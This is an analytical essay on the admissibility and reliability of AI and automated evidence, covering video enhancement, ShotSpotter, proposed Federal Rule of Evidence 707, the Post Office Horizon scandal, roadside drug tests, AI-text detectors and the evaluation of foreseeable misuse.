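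In *Washington v. Puloka* (2024), Judge Leroy McCullough applied *Frye* and asked whether forensic video analysts generally accept this kind of enhancement. The prosecution's analyst said they did not. He found that the enhanced version had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original, so the software had calculated roughly 94 percent of them. Ordinary enlargement also calculates new pixels, but it uses a fixed formula that another analyst can check and repeat. The AI model filled in detail based on patterns in its training videos, and Booth did not know which videos those were. McCullough excluded the enhanced version. He wrote that the software used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown", and worried that arguing about it would become a trial within the trial.

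The result seems right, but the lack of testing is a better reason for it than the software's opacity. Someone could have filmed staged fights with a good camera, blurred the recordings, sharpened them with the software and counted how often it added or removed a gun. If it almost never did, it would matter much less that nobody could follow the calculation. Without such a test, the jury would have seen a clear picture with no way to tell which details the phone had recorded and which the software had added.

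In this case, the court excluded evidence offered by the defendant. Jurors can't easily discount a video once they have watched it, and they would have had no basis for deciding which of its details supported him. These are reasons not to hold a defendant's evidence to a lower standard, even though he needs only to raise a reasonable doubt.

Gunshot detection also produces definite-looking results from poor recordings. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones on buildings and poles. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so a microphone that picks up a bang a tenth of a second after another is about 34 metres farther from the source. Software can use these time differences between several microphones to calculate a location. It also classifies the noise as gunfire or something else, and a human reviewer confirms or changes that label before police receive an alert.

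In May 2020 Michael Williams drove a wounded young man, Safarian Herring, to a Chicago hospital, where Herring died. Williams said someone in another car had fired the shot, but prosecutors said Williams had fired it inside his own car. According to a 2021 Associated Press investigation, their main evidence was a silent security video of the car and a ShotSpotter alert. The software had first labelled the noise a firecracker, with 98 percent confidence, and a reviewer had changed the label to a gunshot. An engineer later moved the reported address about a mile, to the street where Williams had been driving. The company said he was correcting the address to match the location its sensors had recorded.

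Even if both changes were correct, the alert could hardly settle the case. In its standard contracts, ShotSpotter promised to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire and to locate it within 25 metres. But prosecutors argued that this shot was fired inside a car, where doors and glass muffle the sound. A location accurate to within 25 metres also can't distinguish a shot in Williams's car from one in a car beside it.

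No one had a good error rate for the alerts either. The company advertised an accuracy of 97 percent, based on mistakes reported by police customers. The FBI's old fingerprint figure of one error in 11 million had a similar basis. Chicago's inspector general found that only about 9 percent of some 50,000 alerts had led to evidence of a gun crime. That isn't an error rate either, because someone can fire a gun and leave nothing for police to find. A proper test would set off gunshots and firecrackers at known places, including inside parked cars, and compare the alerts with what happened.

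The Cook County public defender asked for a *Frye* hearing on the technology. Prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence instead, and in July 2021 they asked the judge to dismiss the case for lack of evidence. By then Williams had spent nearly a year in jail. The court never ruled on whether the alert was admissible, but the request for a hearing helped him more than any ruling on the alert's weight could have. That help came very late because admissibility rules govern the trial, and he was jailed long before one.

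In *State v. Hill* (2014), the Nebraska Supreme Court upheld a judge who had examined the reliability of ShotSpotter testimony before admitting it. In *People v. Hardy* (2021), a California appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on the technology before admitting the evidence.

One case gives some support to the view that jurors can cope. A police officer in Rochester, New York, shot Silvon Simmons in 2016 and said that Simmons had fired first. ShotSpotter's software had classified the noise as a helicopter. Reviewers changed the label to gunfire, and the number of shots rose from three to four, then to five after police asked the company to look again. The jury heard about this and acquitted Simmons of attempted murder, but convicted him of possessing a gun. The judge later threw out that conviction because he considered the ShotSpotter evidence unreliable. Cross-examination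 worked fairly well here because the records showed that the label and the number of shots had changed, but an analyst who runs an unusual sample once, at the usual settings, leaves no such record.

### Giving the defence a way to test the tool

Defendants have often asked for a program's source code, and developers usually reply that it is a trade secret. A California appeals court accepted that argument for TrueAllele in *People v. Chubbs* (2015), but a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the same program in *State v. Pickett* (2021). TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, had said that an expert reading the program's 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years. The time required is a reason to let the defence use search tools and run the code, but only a weak reason to withhold it.

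Access to source code has revealed problems. New York City's laboratory wrote its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge who now sits on the evidence rules committee, ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence in *United States v. Johnson*. The defence expert, Nathan Adams, found that the program sometimes discarded the data from a locus without alerting the analyst. The laboratory had not disclosed this step and said it had little effect on results, but a defendant could not have known to ask about it without the code.

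Reading the code is a good way to find mistakes of this kind, but it can't show how often a correctly written program will be wrong about a muffled gunshot. For a neural network, the code is even less informative, because the behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training. A defence team would usually learn more from a working copy and permission to experiment with it.

Rediet Abebe and colleagues, in *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022), propose a method for such experiments, which they call robust adversarial testing. It adapts an idea from machine learning, where researchers measure how badly a model can do when conditions shift, as well as how it does on average. For a gunshot alert, it might run as follows:

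1. The defence identifies features of the case that could affect the result, such as a closed car, nearby tall buildings or a distant microphone.
2. It defines a set of test conditions that fit what is known about the case.
3. It runs the software on sounds with ground truth under each of these conditions.
4. It looks for the condition with the highest error rate and reports that rate to the court.
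5. The prosecution can answer that the condition doesn't fit the facts, or run more tests of its own.

The measure in the fourth step is

worst-case error = the highest error rate under any condition in the set

Suppose the error rates under four conditions are 1, 1, 2 and 16 percent. A validation study with equal numbers of cases from each condition would report the average, 5 percent. If the defendant's case could well fall under the fourth condition, the jury ought to hear about the 16 percent error rate.

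The approach addresses the weakest part of the "goes to weight" ruling by giving the jury a measurement instead of a vague warning. It also lets the side with a motive to find failures look for them. But that side could choose extreme conditions, and any program will fail if the conditions are extreme enough, so a judge would have to require that each condition be consistent with the evidence in the case.

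Searching through many conditions can also turn up a bad result by luck. Imagine a program that errs 5 percent of the time under every condition, and a defence expert who tries 50 conditions with 20 tests each. The chance of four or more errors in one set of 20 is about 1.6 percent. The chance that at least one of the 50 sets has that many is

1 − (1 − 0.016)^50 ≈ 55 percent

The expert would more often than not find at least one condition with an apparent error rate of 20 percent or more. The remedy is to retest the worst condition with new samples and report only the second result.

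Money and permission are bigger obstacles to testing than statistics. A public defender with a heavy caseload can't easily pay for thousands of test runs, and a developer may refuse to license its product to someone looking for failures. Abebe and colleagues argue for policy changes to remove such barriers. If a developer refuses all testing, a judge could reasonably hold that against the party offering the evidence, because that party chose the tool and has to prove it is reliable.

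### The rise and stall of Rule 707

Everything so far assumes that the proponent calls an expert. If a police officer who "pressed the button" on a face recognition system reports what came out, Rule 702 does not clearly apply, because it governs testimony by experts. The evidence could then escape the reliability test because the officer is not an expert. The evidence committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap.

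Under the text the committee published in August 2025, machine-generated evidence offered without an expert had to meet the four requirements of Rule 702 if that rule would have applied to the same conclusion from a witness. The output of "simple scientific instruments" was exempt. The committee had considered amending Rule 702 itself but thought a section on machines would be too specific for a general rule that had just changed.

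The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. According to Furman's report, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers, in *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, endorsed the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

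Many critics disliked the wording. "Machine-generated" could cover an email or a fax, and it was unclear which instruments counted as simple. Others thought the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, argued in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) that the text would encourage unreliable evidence, since a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert could seem to encourage leaving the expert out. Roth replied in a letter, quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, that "the status quo already allows this." She was right about the law, but a new rule can still make a practice more common, and the committee changed the draft to discourage leaving the expert out.

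Critics also said there was no problem to solve. One witness wrote in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) that a search in January had found no case of anyone trying to offer generative AI conclusions without an expert. But generative AI is only one kind of AI used to produce evidence, and a search of published opinions misses guilty pleas and evidence that nobody challenged. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, told the committee in May that defenders were already seeing AI evidence. She distinguished copying a phone's contents, which may need no expert, from feeding those contents to an AI tool that infers who knows whom.

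On 7 May 2026 the committee considered three new versions. One required an expert to establish reliability to the judge, and another required an expert at the trial as well. Members preferred a middle version with these main features:

- It applies to "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set.
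- It repeats the requirements of Rule 702 in its own text and places the burden on the proponent.
- The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances the judge can accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies.
- The proponent must give reasonable notice, so that the other side has a fair chance to respond.
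- It exempts facts that are beyond reasonable dispute, such as a distance from Google Maps.

The committee's draft note, which would guide judges in applying the rule, lists "function creep", the use of a process for purposes its makers did not intend, as a danger. Under the note, judges would consider whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether anyone has validated the process in "circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". They would also consider what records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can get access to the system, for example through research licences. If this rule had applied in Williams's case, a prosecutor who offered the alert without an expert would have needed evidence about shots inside cars.

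"Sufficiently similar" is vague, as it was in the dispute over DNA mixtures. Judges could make it more definite by asking which differences between the tests and the case are known to change error rates, and whether the tests include conditions at least as hard as those in the case. The draft is clearer about systems that nobody can explain. Under the draft, the judge should find in most such cases that the proponent has not shown reliability, but an expert can overcome this by describing the training and the validation studies that show a low error rate. This gives test results more weight than an explanation, which is right for a large model.

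A weakness of the redraft is that an expert might satisfy the judge, perhaps with only an affidavit, and the jury might then hear the output at trial from someone who can't answer questions about it. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from an organisation of companies and defence lawyers, asks whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence without an expert to cross-examine. The draft note acknowledges the concern and suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that a machine is reliable. That warning would be little help to a juror choosing between the rows of the likelihood ratio table. If the proponent has already found an expert for the hearing, bringing the same person to the trial would usually cost little more.

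A notice requirement can also be a problem for defendants, who may not know until the prosecution has presented its case that they will need AI evidence to answer it. Roth suggested an exception for good cause.

Because the changes were substantial, the committee would have to publish the rule again. It chose instead to discuss the rule with AI specialists and litigators in the autumn, on 15 October according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). Rule 707 remains a draft with no legal force, and in May Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdens on litigators and how to define AI.

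### Whether the existing rules are enough

The Justice Department would be content to see the project end. According to Proskauer, it thinks that Rule 702 already covers AI-generated evidence and that the new rule addresses speculative future needs. At the May meeting, the department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, added that judges can demand an expert under Rule 611, which lets them control how parties present evidence. She also feared that the rule would apply to tools courts routinely use that combine AI with other technology.

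Rule 701 also helps the department's case. It forbids ordinary witnesses to give opinions based on specialised knowledge, so a judge could stop an officer from interpreting a face recognition score. But an officer who only reads out the result can say that he is giving no opinion of his own. Roth told the committee that a judge can now admit an analysis by phone-examination software through such a witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny. The department has shown that a careful judge can keep bad AI evidence out, but not that the existing rules require every judge to do so. Because the department prosecutes federal crimes, a new rule would often give it more to prove.

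Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes to use the hearsay rule instead. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming article. In outline, the argument is:

1. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.
2. If a person had told the officer the same thing, the testimony would generally be inadmissible hearsay.
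3. The difference exists because the rules define hearsay as the statement of a person.
4. Lawmakers should therefore extend the definition to statements by AI.
5. Some AI statements would still come in, because the hearsay rules already have a framework for separating evidence that courts should admit from evidence they should exclude.

Bellin's proposal to apply hearsay law to program output is appealingly simple. It would have changed the argument about the Google Earth tack, which the appeals court admitted because no person had made the statement. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the main remedy for hearsay is to bring in the speaker for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin could answer that the output should be excluded when no hearsay exception applies, so the objection isn't decisive.

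A greater difficulty is that hearsay exceptions mostly concern how a statement came about. The exception for business records depends on whether an organisation makes such records routinely and whether there is reason to distrust them. A company that issues thousands of gunshot reports a year might qualify even if it had never tested its system inside a car. Bellin's rule would usefully exclude the officer's chatbot evidence, but it wouldn't replace a requirement to show that a tool works under the conditions of the case. Experts could also still rely on AI under Rule 702.

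### Ontario's draft and England's presumption

Ontario is also writing rules for AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, but only for civil cases. Wilbur (2026) reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that the province's Civil Rules Committee expected to have the text in November.

In England and Wales, a 1984 statute required anyone offering a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, thought this impractical as computers became more complicated and more common, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts have since relied on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. This avoids a good deal of pointless work when the evidence comes from a supermarket till or a telephone bill.

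The presumption did great harm when the Post Office used it. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a branch accounting system run by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the person in charge. Courts convicted more than 900 people over the following years, many after prosecutions by the Post Office itself. In 2019, in a civil case brought by Alan Bates and other branch managers, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely.

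Prosecutors had chosen their cases from the accounts that Horizon showed as short, so its overall reliability did not establish that those shortfalls were real. In a hypothetical example, 12,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and a bug creates a false shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. The system is right 99.99 percent of the time, yet it produces about 62 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest managers cause another 62, the bug causes half of all shortfalls.

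A defendant could defeat the presumption with evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error records, and branch managers could see only that their accounts didn't balance. Seema Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for more disclosure before a jury convicted her of theft in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. At her trial, a Fujitsu engineer gave evidence against her and answered questions about the system. The trial had an expert witness and cross-examination, but neither helped much without the records. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office concluded that the engineer had known about bugs and failed to disclose them to courts. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

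In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by Paul Marshall proposed to the Ministry of Justice that a party relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known faults, error logs, audits and software changes. If these gave reason for doubt, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. This would keep simple cases cheap and put the work on whoever has the records. It would help less when sound software is put to an untested use, because the software may not log any errors, so the first disclosure should also include the conditions in which the system has been tested.

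The Ministry opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It proposed to exempt material such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings from any new rule. Exempting breath-test readings looks unwise after New Jersey's experience with the Alcotest.

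## Counting predictable misuse in an evaluation

By the time a judge considers an out-of-range use, police have often arrested someone because of it. The company that sells a tool, or the police force or hospital that buys it, could look for such uses beforehand. An ordinary validation study is unlikely to find them, because its participants follow instructions that real operators sometimes don't follow.

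### What foreseeable misuse covers

Foreseeable misuse is use that goes against the instructions in a way the developer or deployer could have predicted. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool, such as a police force. Article 3 of the EU AI Act similarly defines it as use outside a system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Under the Act, the intended purpose depends on sales materials as well as instructions, so a company can't easily advertise a use and then exclude it in the manual.

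Out-of-range use is not always misuse. An operator who follows the instructions exactly can still leave the tested range if the instructions permit something that nobody has tested.

The definition also leaves out the operator's motive, which can vary a good deal. Imagine a chemical test that changes colour when it touches cocaine. The instructions say to keep it cool, use it only on powders and have a laboratory confirm any positive result. People might depart from them in these ways:

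- An officer leaves the kits in a hot car without realising that heat can spoil them. This is an honest use error.
- An officer knows that the result needs confirming but tells a prosecutor that the powder is definitely cocaine. This is reckless use.
- A forensic chemist uses the test on a liquid, after trying it on liquids of known composition. Doctors call it off-label use when they prescribe a drug for a condition that the regulator hasn't approved it for, and it can be good practice.
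- An officer who wants to frame someone adds cocaine to the sample. This is malicious misuse.

A heat-sensitive label on the packet would help the officer with the hot car, but a reckless officer already knows the rule and needs a supervisor who enforces it. The chemist mainly needs to keep a record of the trial on known liquids. Someone framing a suspect will look for a way around any safeguard, so developers have to test for that separately, with people trying to defeat the tool. It is easier to estimate how often trusted operators go wrong, because they have less reason to hide what they do.

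Medical device makers have worked on this problem for much longer than AI developers. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, treats misuse as foreseeable if it can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", whether deliberate or accidental. A companion standard on usability, IEC 62366-1, uses the term "use error" instead of "user error" because a badly designed device may have caused the mistake. It excludes "abnormal use", a deliberate violation that no further reasonable change to the user interface could control, so a manufacturer can't dismiss a violation as abnormal if a reasonable change to the interface would probably have prevented it.

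ISO 14971 also ranks the remedies. A manufacturer should remove a hazard through design if possible and otherwise add protection, such as an alarm or a lock. Warnings and training come last, for whatever risk remains.

For AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to take account of data collected after release. But the step that requires measures against these risks refers only to those identified in intended use. Article 14 partly fills this gap by requiring human oversight that aims to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse too. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable misuse that could cause harm. The Act limits providers' duty to risks they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

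Most of these duties don't apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including those in education and law enforcement. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the rules will apply to those systems from 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products such as medical devices.

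### Roadside drug tests

American police have used colour-changing drug tests since the 1970s. An officer puts a sample into a pouch of chemicals and compares the resulting colour with a chart. The chemicals can also react with legal substances, so a positive result doesn't establish that a powder is an illegal drug. In 2023 the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, found that common medicines such as Benadryl could cause a positive result in its cocaine kits. The manufacturer's chief executive described false positives as inherent to the tests.

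Manufacturers of roadside drug tests typically tell police to have a laboratory confirm the result. *Guilty until Proven Innocent* (Miller, Heaton and Sturges, 2023), a study from the Quattrone Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that 16 of the 18 prosecutors' offices that replied to its questions let people plead guilty to drug possession before a laboratory had tested the substance. All 18 required a laboratory test before a trial, so they evidently didn't regard the roadside result as proof. Eighteen offices is a small sample, but in a federal survey of 146 laboratories, 46 percent similarly said they did not test a sample once the defendant had pleaded guilty.

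In Harris County, Texas, a laboratory eventually found no illegal drugs in the samples of 212 people whom courts had already convicted. All of them had pleaded guilty, on average four days after their arrest, compared with 22 days for people who really had possessed drugs. Of the 212, 93 percent had gone to jail or prison. In Oklahoma City, Cody Gregg, a homeless man who couldn't afford bail, pleaded guilty to cocaine trafficking and received a 15-year sentence for having powdered milk from a food pantry.

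The manufacturer's warning did little to protect these people because it was meant for the officer who opened the packet. A prosecutor can offer a plea deal without seeing the instructions. The defendant may then have to choose between waiting weeks in jail for a laboratory result and accepting an offer that gets him out sooner. As with face recognition, calling the result only a lead offers little protection if nobody checks it before someone loses his freedom because of it.

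Miller and colleagues estimate that American police make about 1.55 million drug arrests a year and use colour tests in about half of them, or 773,000. Because they had no national error rate for the tests, they used seven sets of laboratory data, in which an average of 3.7 percent of suspected drugs contained no controlled substance. Applying that share to the 773,000 arrests gives an estimate of nearly 30,000 people a year wrongly implicated by a test.

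This estimate is rough because the laboratory data include samples never tested at the roadside and leave out many cases that ended in a plea. The seven figures also range from 1.3 percent in Wyoming to 6.6 percent in Virginia, which would mean between about 10,000 and 51,000 people. The claim that most of these arrests led to wrongful convictions is weaker, since Miller and colleagues had no data on how the cases ended and assumed a 90 percent conviction rate for one of their calculations.

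Local audits have found higher rates, but they are easy to misread. In Savannah, Georgia, 6 of 39 positive roadside results were wrong, which Miller and colleagues report as a false positive rate of 15.4 percent. That figure is the share of positive results that were wrong, as in NIJ's account of the fingerprint study. The audit can't show how often harmless samples test positive. All six of its harmless samples did, but police had selected the samples from drug arrests. A harmless powder that tests negative usually doesn't lead to an arrest, so the audit wouldn't have included it.

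The Colorado General Assembly (2025) found that people regularly pleaded guilty without laboratory confirmation even though vendors warned that colour tests for drugs were only preliminary. Its *House Bill 26-1020*, approved in March 2026, requires police to issue a summons instead of making an arrest when they have used a colour test and the only suspicion is low-level possession. Before accepting a guilty plea to possession, the judge must tell the defendant that colour tests can give false positives and that defendants have the right to request a laboratory test. Complete Colorado's *New Colorado law slaps guardrails on faulty roadside drug tests* (2026) describes the state as the first to pass such a law.

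The summons is probably the more useful part, because people who aren't in jail have less reason to accept a quick deal. The judge's statement is another warning, though at least the defendant hears it when he has to decide. It also wrongly says that the tests have "known error rates". Nobody knows the rate, and someone who hears that it is known may assume it is low.

Hospitals may have a similar problem. *Tens of Thousands of Mothers Were Flagged to Police* (Castellano, 2026) reports that police received allegations of drug use during pregnancy in more than 70,000 cases, and that the drug tests given at childbirth are flawed. The total doesn't show how many of the women were wrongly accused.

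### Detectors of AI-written text

Companies that make AI-text detectors have also relied on warnings. OpenAI released a detector in January 2023 and told people not to use it as a primary decision-making tool. In OpenAI's tests, the detector flagged 26 percent of AI-written texts and 9 percent of human-written ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of 26 ÷ 9, or about 3. If students had used AI for 200 of 1,000 essays, the detector would have flagged 52 of those and 72 of the other 800. OpenAI withdrew the detector six months after its release because of its low accuracy.

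Turnitin, whose plagiarism software many universities use, claims a false positive rate below 1 percent for its AI-writing detector. Even a rate that low can lead to many false accusations. Vanderbilt University calculated that, at a 1 percent rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022. It switched the detector off in 2023.

The rate can also depend on who wrote the essay. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford gave seven detectors 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61 percent of these essays, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors have changed since then, so the 61 percent figure shouldn't be applied to current ones. A university with many foreign students would still need an error rate measured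 on essays like theirs.

Turnitin tells universities not to punish a student solely because of its detector's score. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90 percent of them involving AI, and dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. The university said it had immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone, and it stopped using the detector in March 2025. A dismissal doesn't prove that the student was innocent, so the dismissal rate isn't the detector's error rate. But some staff evidently referred students based on the score alone, despite Turnitin's warning.

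### Testing the tool and the user together

In the drug and cheating cases, people gave a result more weight than it deserved. People can also get poor results from a good tool by giving it too little information or overlooking its best answer. A test of the tool alone will miss both problems.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of chatbots with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on what the person in each should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, and asked them to work out what to do and which conditions were relevant. Each group gave 600 answers.

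The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The results for naming at least one relevant condition were:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in its conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

The first drop seems to come mostly from missing information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The second drop happened because participants often didn't adopt the right suggestion. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, a third of them correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking the correct ones. Compared with chatbot users, people without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of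 naming a relevant condition. The models alone were right about what to do 56.3 percent of the time. The groups using them were right less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as people without a chatbot.

Tests without real users would not have predicted this. A model sometimes scored above 80 percent on exam questions about the same conditions when the people using it scored below 20 percent in the scenarios. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

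The models in the 2024 trial named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when they had the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped. Current models are much better, but to do better in such a trial they would have to ask about missing symptoms and make their best suggestion clearer. More exam questions wouldn't show whether they do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes the related argument that tests of medical chatbots start too late in the patient's path.

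Exam-style tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, that had to judge how urgently a patient needed care. Their accuracy rose from 63.6 to 70.1 percent when the researchers replaced the exam format with ordinary patient messages. No real patients took part, so the study didn't measure how well people would use these models.

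People with medical training seem to benefit more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. Medical students probably know which findings to mention and which suggestions make sense, though the cases also differed from those in the British trial.

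A model's wrong answer can mislead even experts. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone and then again after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

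Most of those harmful changes happened when a source seemed to support the model's mistake. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that a detective who checks a chatbot's citations will catch its errors, unless someone has tested detectives doing this.

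### How to run the evaluation

Take a police force that wants a chatbot to translate seized text messages. The instructions allow typed messages in Spanish or French, and require a human translator to confirm anything that will go into a charging decision. An evaluation that counts foreseeable misuse could go like this:

1. Observe real use. During a pilot, the force records every request and sits with some of the detectives as they work. *More than Decision Support* (2026) used a diary for a similar purpose, asking patients for transcripts of their chatbot conversations, their reasons for asking and what their doctors had said. People may be more careful when someone is watching, so the force should also look at a random sample of ordinary requests.
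2. List the likely deviations. Detectives might paste in Portuguese, photograph a cracked screen, or ask whether a message is a threat instead of asking what it says. Complaints about similar tools would suggest others.
3. Estimate how often each one happens. If 80 of 400 randomly chosen requests are out of range, the share is 20 percent, give or take about 4 points.
4. Test each deviation on messages with known translations. Detectives should enter the requests themselves, because simulated users may make different mistakes.
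5. Test the safeguards by randomly assigning detectives to different versions. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes a trial of this type, which compared ordinary search results, an AI summary and a chatbot that helped people judge sources without answering their medical question.
6. Keep checking after release. The force should have human translators redo a random sample of translations, whether or not anyone complained and however the case ended.

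A small test with users can find problems but can't show that they are rare. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends that the final usability test of a medical device include at least 15 people from each group of users. If one user in five makes a certain mistake, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 15 will make it. But if none of them does, the true rate could still be as high as 18 percent.

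*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a safeguard that could be tested in the same way. The tool displays a message to patients that no professional has reviewed its output. Giving some patients a version without this message would show whether it changes what they do.

### What a safeguard gains and costs

Suppose 20 percent of requests to the translation tool are out of range and have an error rate of 30 percent, while the rest have an error rate of 1 percent. As with the DNA samples, the overall rate is a weighted average:

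0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%

A developer who tested only the permitted uses would report 1 percent. That figure is useful to a careful detective with a Spanish text message, but a police force deciding whether to buy the tool needs the 6.8 percent. Publishing both figures would answer any objection that counting detectives' mistakes against the software is unfair, because the buyer could see how much of the problem comes from misuse.

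The force could respond with a warning or with software that refuses some requests. For 1,000 requests, assuming the warning puts off one out-of-range request in ten and the software stops three in four:

| Safeguard | Out-of-range requests that go ahead | Wrong translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 68 |
| Warning | 180 | 62 |
| Refusal | 50 | 23 |

With refusal, 2.3 percent of all attempts still produce a wrong translation, or 2.7 percent of the 850 that get an answer. The estimated error rate depends heavily on how common misuse is. If the true share of out-of-range requests were 16 percent instead of 20, the overall error rate without a safeguard would be 5.6 percent. If it were 24 percent, the error rate would be 8.0 percent.

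The software would also block some correct translations. Of the 150 out-of-range requests it refuses, 105 would have produced a correct translation. If it also mistakenly refuses 5 percent of the 800 valid requests, the force loses another 40 translations, nearly all of them correct. In total, the force gives up about 145 correct translations to avoid about 45 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong translation does more than about three times as much harm as a correct one does good.

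A mistranslated joke that gets someone arrested for making threats would easily meet that condition. But if police are searching for a kidnapped child and no translator is awake, a logged override would make sense, with a human translation as soon as possible. If a translator is available, the refusal adds only some delay and expense.

### Who answers for misuse

Developers can change a tool for everyone who uses it, and they may see the same mistake at many customers. Deployers decide who may use it, what training they get and what happens to the results. Operators know the most about the case they are working on. It seems sensible to hold each of them responsible for the misuse they could have predicted and prevented. If a detective makes a reckless request that the developer could have blocked with an obvious safeguard, both are to blame.

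Developers of general-purpose models can object that their products have no particular purpose. As CEE Legal Matters explains, a company might argue that it enabled a use without intending it, so most duties under the EU AI Act should fall on the deployer. Under Article 25, an organisation that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. That is fair when a police force builds its own procedure around a chatbot, because the force knows what the procedure is for. But it is less fair if the developer has seen thousands of police requests in its records and done nothing about them.

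According to CEE Legal Matters, regulators might argue that a company accepts a high-risk use as part of its product when it mentions that use in its policies. This could discourage companies from writing down the misuse they expect. To avoid favoring companies that keep quiet, a regulator should ask what misuse a reasonable search would have found, whether or not the company carried one out.

No developer can foresee everything, but it can predict some kinds of misuse without knowing the details. In 2019, deputies in South Carolina used a drug kit on what turned out to be bird droppings on a car. Few people would have guessed that, but it was predictable that some harmless substances would test positive and that some suspects would plead guilty before a laboratory checked. Once the first such cases came to light, makers and police could expect more of them. A duty to monitor a tool after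 release is much less demanding than a duty to imagine every misuse in advance.

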